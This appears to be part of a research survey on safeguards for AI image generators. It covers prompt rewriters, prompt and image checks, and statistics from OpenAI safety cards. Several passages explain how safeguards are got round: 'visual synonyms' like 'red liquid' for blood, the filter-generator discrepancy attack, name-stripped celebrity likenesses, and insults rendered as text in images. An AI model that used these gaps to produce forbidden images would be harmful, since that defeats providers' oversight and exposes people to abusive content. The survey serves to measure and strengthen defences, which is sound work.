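The DALL·E 3 system rewrote nearly every prompt. Two more recent research systems try to change a prompt only when it looks dangerous, and both also check the finished image.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation*, call their system VALOR. It handles a request in four steps:

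1. **Detection.** VALOR looks for blocked words and compares the prompt's meaning with a list of unsafe phrases. It also looks for acts that would be offensive in a particular place, such as a memorial. A grammar check finds prompts that forbid something, because a generator asked for a sign banning nudity may draw the nudity.
2. **Rewriting.** If VALOR finds a problem, a language model rewrites the prompt under instructions for that type of problem. Other prompts go through unchanged.
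3. **A second text check.** The new prompt replaces the old one only if it passes.
4. **Image check and regeneration.** If the picture fails, VALOR adds words that ask for a safe, respectful illustration and generates it again.

VALOR raised the share of safe pictures produced by Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 67.9 to 92.7 percent on prompts likely to produce sexual images, and from 83.2 to 99.6 percent on prompts from the web forum 4chan. RECE, a competing method that edits the generator itself, did marginally better on the sexual set, at 92.9 percent, but its pictures matched their prompts much less well (21.1 against 27.7 on CLIP score, a standard measure of how well a picture fits a text).

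For harmless prompts, Zhao and colleagues used captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. VALOR and the unprotected generator had the same CLIP score, 24.65. The language model added 0.6 to 2.5 seconds per prompt, depending on the models used. The regeneration step may give an illustration to a user who asked for a photograph, a drawback that such averages can fail to show.

The detection step was essential. In a test of culturally sensitive requests, VALOR wrongly flagged 6.5 percent of acceptable prompts and missed 11.2 percent of unacceptable ones. A version without this step, which rewrote every prompt, missed none but treated every acceptable prompt as a violation. The choice of language model also mattered. With a small 1.8-billion-parameter model, VALOR missed up to a third of the prompts it should have caught in one test.

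Lee, Yoon and Kang (2026), in *SPOT*, start from a mathematical limit. Suppose a prompt gives an unsafe picture 40 percent of the time and the provider will accept only 5 percent. Some pictures then have to change. Lee and colleagues measure the change by total variation (TV), the largest difference between the old and new systems in the probability of any kind of picture. They prove that:

**unsafety after the change ≥ unsafety before − TV**

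In the example, TV must be at least 0.35. If a prompt is already below the limit, TV can be zero. The design goal that follows from the proof is to leave safe prompts alone and change risky ones only as much as necessary.

SPOT approximates this by having a language model propose several rewrites that change only the unsafe parts of the prompt and keep its subject, composition, background and style. It then gives each candidate p′ a score, where p is the original prompt and lower is better:

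**J(p′) = d(p, p′) + α × max(0, u(p′) − τ)**

The distance d measures how much the meaning has changed from the original prompt. The language model estimates the risk u from the text, τ is the highest risk the provider will accept, and α sets the penalty for exceeding it. The original prompt is one of the candidates, so a prompt that already looks safe has a score of zero and stays unchanged. SPOT generates a picture from the best candidate, and a vision model checks the picture against the same τ. If the picture fails, SPOT starts again with new candidates.

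Lee and colleagues compared SPOT and VALOR on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using the same automatic detectors to judge the pictures:

| Measure | No protection | VALOR | SPOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe pictures, CoProV2 prompts | 51% | 16% | 4% |
| Unsafe pictures, I2P prompts | 36% | 18% | 6% |
| Unsafe pictures, Unsafe Diffusion prompts | 52% | 18% | 4% |
| Image quality on harmless captions (FID, lower is better) | 32.34 | 32.61 | 32.46 |
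| Match with harmless captions (CLIP, higher is better) | 33.42 | 33.28 | 33.36 |
| Harmless captions left unchanged | 100% | 92.4% | 97.7% |

The first three rows use collections of prompts meant to elicit unsafe pictures. SPOT was much safer than VALOR, 22 percent faster, and slightly closer to the unprotected generator on harmless captions. Of two other rewriting methods, IPR left only 54.9 percent of harmless captions unchanged, and POSI only 25.9 percent. Lee and colleagues ran the comparison themselves. They tuned SPOT's settings on CoProV2, so the other two collections are the fairer test.

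The safety figures don't isolate the effect of rewriting, because SPOT also rejects unsafe pictures and tries again. It averaged 1.78 attempts per prompt, and for 3.6 percent of prompts it ran out of attempts and returned the last picture anyway. A provider could easily block that picture instead. COCO captions are also a mild test of over-correction, since few resemble requests for war photographs, medical diagrams or horror posters. Lee and colleagues concede that no rewrite can preserve the meaning of a request whose whole point is the unsafe content.

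### The claim that rewriting can only help

Rewriters have become common in open image systems too. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (Boogu Team, 2026) makes an unusually strong case for them. It argues that a good rewriter should translate the user's intent, leaving a clear prompt essentially unchanged and resolving the problem in a vague or contradictory one. It concludes that rewriting under this principle "can only help and never hurt".

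This is a sensible design goal, and SPOT's high share of unchanged captions shows that a system can come close to it on ordinary prompts. But the principle isn't enough to establish the conclusion. Let q(p) be how highly the user would rate the picture that prompt p produces. Rewriting never hurts only if q(R(p)) ≥ q(p) for every prompt. Being able to return p unchanged doesn't guarantee this, because the rewriter would have to do so every time its own version was worse, and it has to choose before any picture exists. For example, the rewriter that added people to the potato kingdom could presumably have left them out.

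The Boogu Team's results include a counterexample. On sexual and other unsafe prompts, rewriting lost to the baseline more often than it won, with a ratio of wins plus ties to losses plus ties below 1. The team explains that its rewriter sanitizes such prompts on purpose, which may make the pictures less faithful to the request. That is a reasonable choice, but it gives the user a worse result in order to meet the provider's standard. A rewriter that acted only as a translator would pass on a clearly specified request for a forbidden picture unchanged.

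The team also warns that a rewriter tuned for one generator can produce prompts that make another's pictures worse, because each generator learns from its own style of caption. Services like OpenRouter that pair one company's chat model with another's generator face this risk.

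## Why a prompt check and an image generator can read the same words differently

The prompt check and the image generator may interpret the same prompt differently. Testers of early versions of OpenAI's DALL·E 3 found that harmless words could produce pictures the rules forbade. OpenAI called these words "visual synonyms" and gave the example of "red liquid" instead of "blood".

"Red liquid" can describe blood, but it can also describe wine, paint or cranberry juice, so a check that blocked the phrase would block those too. In a picture, the rest of the scene determines which liquid a viewer takes it for. Testers similarly produced likenesses of public figures from keywords that hinted at the person without naming them. OpenAI concluded that such "visual synonyms" expose a weakness in input classifiers, and that a system needs several layers of protection.

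Alarming words can also lead to harmless pictures. *InGuard* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) ran 10,000 prompts through five open generators and had a vision model judge the results. Prompts labeled as risky produced a risky picture in 21.6 to 94 percent of cases, depending on the type of content and the generator. Harmless prompts did so in at most 3.2 percent of cases in any category.

### Filter-generator discrepancy

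Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, gave the mismatch a name, filter-generator discrepancy, and a definition. Let A_F(p, c) stand for how recognizable a visual concept c is to the prompt check F when it reads the prompt p, and let A_G(p, c) stand for the same thing in the image generator G. A change from p to a new prompt p′ exploits the discrepancy if:

**A_F(p′, c) ≪ A_F(p, c), while A_G(p′, c) ≈ A_G(p, c)**

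Changing p to p′ makes the concept much less recognizable to the check but leaves it about as recognizable to the generator. In OpenAI's example, c is blood, p contains the word "blood" and p′ contains "red liquid". Nobody can observe A_F or A_G directly, so the definition describes a kind of failure but can't be used to score it exactly.

A discrepancy requires both that the prompt pass the check and that the generator still recognize the forbidden concept. Replacing the blood with flowers would get the prompt past the check, but the generator would then draw flowers. A chat model that rewrites prompts for safety is meant to make this kind of change, so that neither the check nor the generator can recognize the forbidden concept. A rewriter that removes only a name, as DALL·E 3's did with LeBron James, can create the discrepancy by accident.

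Li, Wang and Wang tested deliberate changes of this kind on six systems, each pairing one of two known filters with one of three open versions of Stable Diffusion. None of the systems had a chat model to refuse the request or an image check to block the result. An attempt counted as a success if at least one of four pictures was unsafe. The average success rate was 29.2 percent according to one automated judge and 33.3 percent according to another. Commercial products use different filters and more of them, and the team's one commercial test was small, so these averages do not estimate how often a product such as ChatGPT would fail.

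### Two models with two objectives

A prompt check is typically trained on texts labeled as allowed or forbidden. Its output is small, often a single decision, so training favors features that separate the two groups, and the model can discard the rest. This training does little to make the check retain visual details, such as what a liquid looks like.

An image generator learns from pictures and their captions. It needs color, texture and position to reproduce a picture, and the captions don't label which pictures are forbidden. A good generator treats "blood" and "red liquid" on a battlefield alike because they should lead to similar pictures. But the two phrases tend to appear in different kinds of text, so a check trained on text can easily treat them differently, even though both models may be doing their own jobs well.

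The differences start with how the models split up the text. A language model divides a sentence into tokens, which are whole words or parts of words from a fixed list. Two models with different lists will divide the same sentence differently, so one may keep a word whole while the other splits it. Each model then turns the tokens into embeddings, long lists of numbers that represent their meaning in context. Because the two models learned their embeddings separately, phrases that are close together in one may be far apart in the other.

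The models may also differ greatly in size. A prompt check has to be fast, so providers often use a small model for it. The two separate text classifiers in *InGuard* have 182 million and 282 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). FLUX.2-klein, a generator in the same study, encodes its prompts with Qwen3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. An encoder that large may pick up the meaning of an unusual phrase that a small check misses.

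### Asking for something to be left out

Suppose an advertiser asks for a street scene with no weapons. A check that interprets the sentence correctly should approve the request, but the generator may still draw a weapon.

Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026) measured this failure with harmless subjects in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*. They wrote prompts in pairs, such as one that puts an ambulance on a rural road and one that says there isn't an ambulance there. People who didn't know the prompts then looked at pictures from two open generators. The thing the prompt had ruled out was still visible in 87.3 percent of the pictures.

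On identical prompts, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 scored about 3.5 times the average of three open generators for responding to negation, but its score was still only 0.093, where 1 would be perfect. The scoring is probably too harsh, since human raters found more clear successes than the automatic scores indicated, although they rated only the open generators.

To control for other sources of difficulty, such as negated prompts mentioning more things, *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts with the same number of objects and statements, such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup". The cup had to appear in both cases, so a generator couldn't pass by leaving it out. Nine of eleven generator setups did worse on a single negated statement than on a single positive one. For color, accuracy fell from 85.0 to 31.3 percent. In 41.5 percent of the failed statements across the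 whole benchmark, the picture showed exactly what the prompt had ruled out.

A better text encoder may not fix this. Elfatairy and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a version whose encoder other researchers had trained to handle negation. Overall accuracy rose only from 14.5 to 14.9 percent, though the two versions ran with slightly different settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the encoder's effect. Still, an encoder that distinguishes "red" from "not red" helps only if the rest of the generator has learned to use that distinction.

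These results suggest that when a chat model rewrites a prompt to add "no blood" as a precaution, it may make blood more likely to appear. Describing what should be in the picture would be safer. A separate negative prompt, like the ones He and colleagues used, also avoids relying on the generator to interpret the word "no".

Prompt checks also have trouble with negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the ordinary question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one in 37 to 71 percent of cases. The rate was about 40 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna. Answering a quiz question differs from applying a safety policy, but *Lost in Moderation* (2025) also cites negation as one reason commercial moderation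 services missed some hate speech.

If an advertiser requests a picture with no weapons, a prompt check that overlooks "no" will refuse the harmless request. If the check interprets "no" correctly but the generator doesn't, the picture will include a weapon, and only an image check can stop it. Improving how the prompt check handles language prevents the mistaken refusal but doesn't keep the generator from adding the weapon.

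### Checking meaning instead of words

The most obvious fix is to check what the whole prompt describes. A language model could treat red liquid pooling under an injured soldier as blood. OpenAI's 2026 switch to policy checks by a language model is a step toward this.

Larger models are slower and cost more to run, and they still miss some harmful text and flag some harmless text. In an example from *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models used as moderators, OLMo-2-7B passed a statement that favored excluding disabled children from public schools but contained no slur. Gemma-2-9B correctly flagged it.

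False alarms often come from individual words. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that its safety classifier sometimes flagged harmless prompts because of surface cues, or confused mentioning a sensitive subject with endorsing harm, although some of the supposed errors came from debatable labels. In *Lost in Moderation*, words such as "gay", "hindu" and "disabled" were among the biggest contributors to false alarms. But in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025), about half of GPT-4o's false alarms on harmless comments involved no offensive term, so removing trigger words wouldn't solve the whole problem.

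These four studies tested moderation of ordinary text, so their error rates may not apply to image prompts. Even a check that interpreted every prompt correctly could only predict how a particular generator would draw it.

### Using the generator's own representation

Another fix is to run the check on the embeddings that the generator will use. The check then doesn't depend on a second model splitting and encoding the text the same way the generator does. *SafeGuider* (2025) does this with Stable Diffusion 1.4 by giving a small classifier the embedding of the token that marks the end of the prompt.

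Wang and colleagues use an average of the embeddings of all the tokens. Their check was more accurate than either separate text classifier on all five generators:

| Measure | Separate classifiers | Check on the generator's embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, sexual content | 89.2–90.7% | 93.0–93.8% |
| Accuracy, gore | 92.6–93.7% | 95.2–95.8% |
| False alarms on harmless prompts | 8.0–13.1% | 3.8–6.6% |
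| Added parameters | 182–282 million | 6–16 million |

The improvement in accuracy is modest, but the check adds little computation because the generator has to encode the prompt anyway. However, the provider must train a new version of the check for each generator and needs access to the generator's internals, which a company that rents another company's image model through a developer interface usually doesn't have. The study covered only sexual content, gore and copyrighted characters, and the team lists resistance to deliberate rewording as future work.

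Embeddings also stop short of the picture. As the negation results suggest, a generator may fail to act on a distinction that its encoder makes. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, therefore read the signal later, while the picture is forming. At each denoising step, many diffusion generators run once with the prompt and once without it, then use the difference to strengthen the prompt's influence. The team's check, CSTI, compares the internal activity H in the two runs:

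**D = H(with the prompt) − H(without the prompt)**

D captures what the prompt contributes at that step. CSTI summarizes D at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50, and a simple classifier's output then determines whether generation stops.

The team compared CSTI with other checks on five generators, using eight collections of prompts associated with nudity or violence. To make the comparison fair, it set each check to flag 5 percent of ordinary harmless prompts. A second test used harmless prompts that closely resemble forbidden ones:

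| Check | What it reads | Unsafe prompts caught | Harmless look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW Text Classifier | The words | 25% | 38% |
| Latent Guard | The generator's text embeddings | 40–43% | 14–16% |
| GuardT2I | The generator's text embeddings, turned back into words | 40–42% | 26–33% |
| CSTI | The early stages of the picture | 92–96% | 5–8% |

Two older checks that also read the early stages, IGD and Wukong, caught between 76 and 91 percent, so the advantage isn't limited to the team's own design. But some of it may come from training. The team trained CSTI separately for each generator and type of content. Before the look-alike test, the team also adapted the trainable checks with 200 similar prompts and used the others as released.

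A prompt that gets past a text check doesn't always produce a forbidden picture, so the low catch rates for these checks are also less alarming than they look. Wang and colleagues ran prompts from one of the same collections, MMA-Diffusion, on their five generators and got sexual pictures only 1 to 26 percent of the time.

CSTI cut generation time by 61 to 72 percent for the requests it stopped. But a provider would need a separate detector for every generator and every kind of forbidden content, and CSTI includes detectors only for nudity and violence. It also relies on the denoising steps of a diffusion model, so it wouldn't work unchanged on an autoregressive generator such as GPT-4o's.

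### Judging the picture

Checking the generated image avoids the problem of wording. If the picture shows a bloody corpse, it doesn't matter whether the prompt used "blood" or "red liquid", or whether the generator ignored the word "no".

Checking the finished picture means the provider must generate a blocked picture in full before discarding it. Wang and colleagues avoid some of this work by estimating the final picture about halfway through generation and checking the estimate. This skips at least half of the denoising steps for a blocked request, though the detector scored 0.3 to 1.7 points lower than a check on the finished picture.

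Image checks can also miss things that are plainly visible. OpenAI tested its DALL·E 3 classifier for sexual images on 64 difficult pictures, many of which had only a small offensive area. The first version caught one. OpenAI then cleaned the training data, added examples with small offensive patches and ran the classifier on three overlapping parts of each picture. With these changes, the classifier caught 50.

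A classifier can't always tell what a picture shows from the picture alone. Red paint on a studio floor, for example, can look just like blood. The prompt might show that it's paint by mentioning a painter and a spilled can, but an image check that receives only the picture can't use that information.

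## How well checks on the prompt and on the finished image work together

A provider that checks finished images must first train a model to recognize forbidden ones. In 2023, OpenAI described in unusual detail how it did this for sexual images, including an early shortcut that went wrong.

### Building the image check for DALL·E 3

OpenAI ran its classifier on every picture that DALL·E 3 produced. The classifier used CLIP, a model already trained to match pictures with captions, to turn each picture into a list of numbers describing its content. A much smaller model then turned those numbers into a safety score. OpenAI trained only the small model and left CLIP unchanged. This takes less computation than training both, but the classifier can use only the details that CLIP's numbers preserve.

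The small model needed many pictures labeled as sexual or harmless. As a shortcut, OpenAI had taken the labels from the prompts, which marked some harmless pictures as unsafe. A classifier trained on a text filter's decisions may also learn the filter's mistakes. This is especially harmful in an image check because its main purpose is to catch what the prompt check misses.

Checking every label by hand would have taken too long, so OpenAI used a Microsoft image moderation service to score how likely each picture was to be sexual. The service's own yes-or-no decisions were unreliable for this purpose, so OpenAI ranked the pictures by score, checked a sample of 1,024 by hand, and used the results to choose its own cutoff for relabeling the rest.

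To teach the classifier to spot small offensive areas, OpenAI took 100,000 harmless pictures and 100,000 sexual ones, and covered a fifth of each harmless picture with a sexual one. A classifier trained only on these examples could have learned to detect any pasted patch, regardless of its content, so OpenAI also made copies with a harmless picture pasted in the same place.

Before the last change, the classifier examined only a square from the center of each picture, which leaves out the ends of a wide or tall image. The new version scored three sections and kept the highest score.

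OpenAI measured the effect of these changes on three sets of pictures:

| Version of the classifier | Caught, of 64 hard pictures | Caught, pictures from the early trial | False alarms, general test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 1 (1.6%) | 73.5% | 22.3% |
| First version, three sections | 2 (3.1%) | 77.6% | 22.3% |
| Better training settings | 7 (10.9%) | 83.0% | 16.9% |
| Plus cleaned labels | 24 (37.5%) | 89.8% | 9.6% |
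| Plus more cleaned data | 31 (48.4%) | 92.5% | 10.6% |
| Plus pasted patches | 41 (64.1%) | 92.5% | 10.4% |
| Plus three sections | 50 (78.1%) | 93.9% | 10.4% |

Cleaner data accounted for 24 of the 49 additional hard pictures that the final version caught. The pasted patches added 10, the three sections 9, and better training settings 6. These shares depend partly on the order of the changes. When OpenAI tried the three sections on the first version, they helped it catch only one more picture, probably because that version often failed to recognize sexual content even when it was in view.

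On the general test, the classifier's false alarms fell by more than half while the share of sexual pictures it caught stayed at about 88 percent, so it didn't improve simply by blocking more. The 78.1 percent result on the hard set comes from only 64 pictures, and sampling error alone would allow a true rate between about 67 and 86 percent. Many of those pictures also had the small offensive areas that the pasted patches were meant to address.

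For images of child sexual abuse, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a dedicated classifier in November.

### Two checks on the same pictures

By April 2026, OpenAI was checking pictures from ChatGPT Images 2.0 with a safety reasoning model that applies policies across many categories, including a separate one for biological risks. In the Images 2.0 card, OpenAI reported how many violating pictures the prompt check and the image check each caught, and how many the two caught in total. Readers can work out from those counts whether the two checks tend to miss the same pictures.

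OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts intended to produce forbidden pictures. An automated grader judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus to decide whether the picture broke the rules. For each picture that did, OpenAI recorded whether each check would have stopped it. It tested both the ordinary "instant" mode and the thinking mode.

| Result | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
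| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by both | 469 | 173 |
| Caught by the image check alone | 129 | 184 |
| Caught by the prompt check alone | 60 | 49 |
| Caught by at least one | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

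The number caught by both follows from the other counts. In instant mode, for example, 598 + 529 − 658 = 469.

The image check caught more than the prompt check in both modes, but using both worked better than using the image check alone. Adding the prompt check cut the number of violating pictures that would have got through from 87 to 27 in instant mode and from 107 to 58 in thinking mode.

A system that blocks a request when either check flags it also blocks whatever either check flags by mistake. In instant mode, the grader found nothing wrong with 2,427 pictures. OpenAI didn't report how many of those the checks would have blocked, so the test measures the benefit of a second check but not the false alarms it adds.

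The instant-mode test has one picture for each prompt, so it apparently doesn't count refusals by the chat model. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o, these refusals reduced unsafe results but increased over-refusal.

### Whether the checks fail together

If the two checks fail independently, a picture that gets past one is no more likely than any other violating picture to get past the other. The expected number of joint misses is then:

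**expected joint misses = (image-check misses × prompt-check misses) ÷ violating pictures**

In instant mode, the image check missed 685 − 598 = 87 pictures and the prompt check missed 685 − 529 = 156. In thinking mode, the numbers were 464 − 357 = 107 and 464 − 222 = 242. This gives:

**Instant mode: 87 × 156 ÷ 685 = 19.8 expected, 27 observed**

**Thinking mode: 107 × 242 ÷ 464 = 55.8 expected, 58 observed**

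In instant mode, both checks missed about a third more pictures than expected if their misses were independent. The prompt check caught 78 percent of the pictures that the image check caught, but only 69 percent of those that the image check missed. The evidence for this overlap is borderline, since a chi-squared test gives a p-value of about 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in twenty. In thinking mode, the difference is small enough to be noise.

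If the prompt and image checks had failed completely independently of each other, their combined recall in instant mode would have risen only from 96.1 to 97.1 percent. OpenAI would gain more by improving either check than by eliminating the overlap in their failures.

The near-independence is encouraging, but the totals could hide stronger links within categories. Suppose a test has 100 violating sexual pictures and 100 violating violent ones. The prompt check misses 10 of the sexual pictures and 40 of the violent ones, while the image check misses 40 of the sexual pictures and 10 of the violent ones. If the checks were independent within each category, both would miss the same picture about 4 times per category. If they actually do so 6 times, they fail together 50 percent more often than expected. But across both categories, each check misses 50 of 200 pictures, so the 12 joint misses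 are close to the 12.5 expected by chance, and the checks look independent. OpenAI didn't publish the Images 2.0 counts by category, so nobody outside the company can rule this out.

Grader errors could also hide joint failures, because a picture counts as safe and is left out of the calculation if the grader misses its violation. This matters most if the grader tends to miss the same kinds of violations as the checks. People could look for such cases by reviewing a sample of the 2,427 pictures that the grader passed, but the card doesn't mention any human review.

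### Fewer bad pictures, but harder ones to catch

Thinking mode produced far fewer pictures that broke the rules than instant mode did. OpenAI attributes this to training the thinking model to turn a forbidden request into a safe one and draw that instead, an approach it calls "safe completions". The card gives no examples, but the change could be as simple as leaving the wounds out of a battle scene.

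The checks caught a smaller share of the violating pictures that remained. The two effects almost canceled out:

**Instant mode: 22.0% violating × 3.9% missed ≈ 0.87% of all pictures**

**Thinking mode: 6.7% violating × 12.5% missed ≈ 0.84% of all pictures**

In thinking mode, the checks missed 58 of the 464 violating pictures. They would have missed about 18 if they had worked as well as they did in instant mode.

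The most likely explanation is that thinking mode removed the easiest cases before the checks ran. The thinking model can easily recognize and change a flagrantly forbidden request, which is also the kind a prompt check would catch. The remaining requests are harder to catch, so the checks' recall can fall without either check getting worse.

The prompt check's recall fell by 29 percentage points, while the image check's fell by 10. Safe completions may partly explain the difference. The thinking model could remove alarming words from a prompt but leave enough detail for the generator to draw something forbidden, much as DALL·E 3 could draw a celebrity after the rewriter had removed the name. This explanation works only if the prompt check reads the rewritten prompt, and the card doesn't specify which version it reads. Running the check on both versions of each prompt would show whether the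 explanation is correct.

OpenAI reran the same prompts in thinking mode because the first run produced too few violating pictures to measure recall well. The 6,944 attempts average about 2.2 per prompt, so a prompt that repeatedly causes the same failure can appear several times among the 464 violations and the 58 misses. This makes the thinking-mode results less certain than they would be with 6,944 different prompts.

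The difference between 0.87 and 0.84 percent is too small to show that thinking mode is safer. With 27 misses, the true instant-mode rate could be between about 0.6 and 1.3 percent from sampling error alone. The undetected pictures from the two modes may also differ in severity, which OpenAI didn't report.

Another advantage of safe completions over blocking is that the user still gets a picture. It is a better substitute for some requests than for others, and someone who asked for a permitted but violent scene may dislike a softened version. The card doesn't report how often thinking mode changes permitted requests.

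### Images 2.5 on a new test

In September 2026, OpenAI compared two new generators, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, with Images 2.0. It again used prompts intended to produce forbidden pictures, and recorded whether the system made a safe picture, blocked the request or picture, or would have shown an unsafe picture. The first two columns of figures below are for Sunburst, and the last three compare all the generators.

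| Category | Safe picture, Sunburst | Blocked, Sunburst | Unsafe shown, Sunburst | Unsafe shown, Flare | Unsafe shown, Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence or gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
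| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 0.71% | 1.06% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 2.54% | 2.54% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 3.27% | 2.45% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 1.53% | 2.08% |

Sunburst's overall rate of unsafe pictures was a third lower than that of Images 2.0, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Neither was any difference within a category. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which suits systems that have been given the same prompts. The test counts only the prompts on which one system failed and the other succeeded, and checks whether they favor one system by more than chance would explain. Unsafe pictures were rare, so there were few such prompts, and the test could easily have missed a real improvement.

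Some categories were also small. The extremism percentages are consistent with a set of 39 prompts, in which case the 2.56 percent for Images 2.0 would be a single picture.

The change was clearer earlier in the process, where both new generators produced safe pictures significantly more often than Images 2.0 (77.0 and 79.4 percent, against 75.2), and the system blocked correspondingly less. OpenAI didn't adjust for making many comparisons, so a few of its significant results in individual categories could be due to chance.

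For sexual content, Sunburst made a safe picture for only about one prompt in ten, and the checks stopped almost everything else. Most hate prompts led to a safe picture, so there was much less for the checks to stop.

Wrongdoing had the highest rate of unsafe pictures for both new generators. If every blocked request would have produced a forbidden picture, the checks missed about 22 percent of Sunburst's violations in this category (2.86 out of 13.06), compared with 0.6 percent for sexual content. Unlike nudity, which is usually visible, the violation in a picture of a tool or a document may lie only in how someone could use it.

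The September results can't be compared with those from April. Images 2.0 let through 0.87 percent in instant mode and 0.84 percent in thinking mode in April, but 1.64 percent in September. Sunburst, the new generator, let through 1.09 percent, which was lower than the rate for Images 2.0 on the same prompts but would look worse beside the April figures.

The two tests' results are sorted differently, and the prompts, grading or safeguards may also have changed. The September card doesn't specify whether its Images 2.0 results come from instant or thinking mode. It also doesn't separate what the prompt check caught from what the image check caught, so the independence calculation can't be repeated for Images 2.5.

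OpenAI cautions that its automated labels may contain errors and that the results apply only to a fixed set of prompts and the particular safeguards tested. People trying to get around the safeguards can change their approach after each failure, which a fixed set doesn't capture. The results are also one version behind, since OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists a card for Images 2.6.

### Checking an uploaded picture and the prompt together

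Images 2.5 analyzes input images and prompts together to try to catch malicious edits. For example, someone might upload an ordinary photograph of a classmate and ask for bruises on the person's face. The possible harm comes from the combination, since the photograph is harmless by itself and the same instruction would be harmless if the person in the picture were an actor planning stage makeup.

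Separate checks on a photograph and an editing instruction can't handle requests well when the two are harmful only in combination. One check would have to block the photograph regardless of the edit, or the other would have to block the instruction regardless of the photograph, and either would stop many innocent edits. A combined check can take into account both who appears in the picture and what the user wants to do to that person, but it may still be unable to detect whether the person agreed.

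The safety reasoning model in Images 2.0 already read both the prompt and the uploaded picture. The newer card adds combined analysis but reports no separate test of it, so its contribution to the September results is unknown.

### How commercial moderation tools did against human judges

OpenAI relied on an automated grader to decide which pictures broke its rules. For *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) instead had eight people label 1,500 pictures from five open generators, with at least four judging each picture. Most of the pictures came from deliberately harmful prompts, and a control group came from ordinary news captions.

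The team then compared the labels with the decisions of three moderation tools: OpenAI's Moderation API, Amazon's Rekognition and Google's ShieldGemma. Each cell gives precision first and recall second:

| Content | OpenAI Moderation API | Rekognition | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 98.2% / 30.4% | 64.7% / 70.7% | 10.0% / 20.1% |
| Violence or gore | 93.4% / 68.6% | 93.7% / 63.4% | 59.3% / 37.2% |
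| Self-harm | 93.3% / 14.9% | 17.5% / 64.9% | 9.4% / 58.5% |
| Hate speech | 3.5% / 4.3% | 100.0% / 6.8% | 22.4% / 56.0% |
| Harmful stereotypes | 5.2% / 8.2% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 9.9% / 31.7% |

OpenAI's tool rarely raised a false alarm for sexual content, but it missed about 70 percent of the sexual pictures. Much of this is due to a strict cutoff, since the team flagged a picture only if the tool's score reached 0.5. The team also measured how well each tool ranked the pictures using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen violating picture gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

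OpenAI's tool had an AUC of 0.92 for sexual content and 0.95 for self-harm, so a lower cutoff would have caught many more of those pictures, though with more false alarms. Its AUC was only 0.49 for hate speech and 0.47 for stereotypes, which is close to random (0.5), so no cutoff would have made it useful for those two categories.

The annotators' standard was also strict, because even a "mild" rating counted as unsafe. That strictness can't fully explain the tool's low recall for sexual content. The published percentages imply that the tool caught about 56 sexual pictures and that the annotators rated about 127 as moderate or extreme. Even if all 56 were moderate or extreme, the tool would have caught only 44 percent of the pictures in that group.

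These rates look much worse than the 87.3 percent recall OpenAI reported for the image check in instant mode. They aren't directly comparable, because the Moderation API is a different tool from ChatGPT's safety reasoning model and the two tests used different pictures and rules. The API also has no category for stereotypes or hate speech in pictures, so Giakoumoglou and colleagues used its highest score in any category. Their results give developers reason to be wary of using an off-the-shelf tool as their only image check, but they don't contradict OpenAI's figures for its own system.

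Human labels have limits too. The annotators agreed closely on sexual content, violence and self-harm, but less on hate speech and stereotypes. They disagreed, for example, about a picture of a rally with British flags, because the flags alone didn't show that the rally was hateful. All eight annotators had a Greek cultural background, and people from other backgrounds might have judged differently.

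The study tested image moderation without a prompt check in front of it. Many of the harmful prompts used blunt, abusive language, so a prompt check would probably have stopped some of them. It could help most with stereotypes, where the image moderation tools did worst, because a prompt may contain an explicit request for a demeaning caricature even when people looking at the picture might disagree about whether it is one.

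## Harmful text drawn inside an image

A chat model that won't write an insult in its answer may still prompt the image generator for a poster with the insult on it. The user can read the insult either way, but the safeguards on written answers may never check words that are part of a picture.

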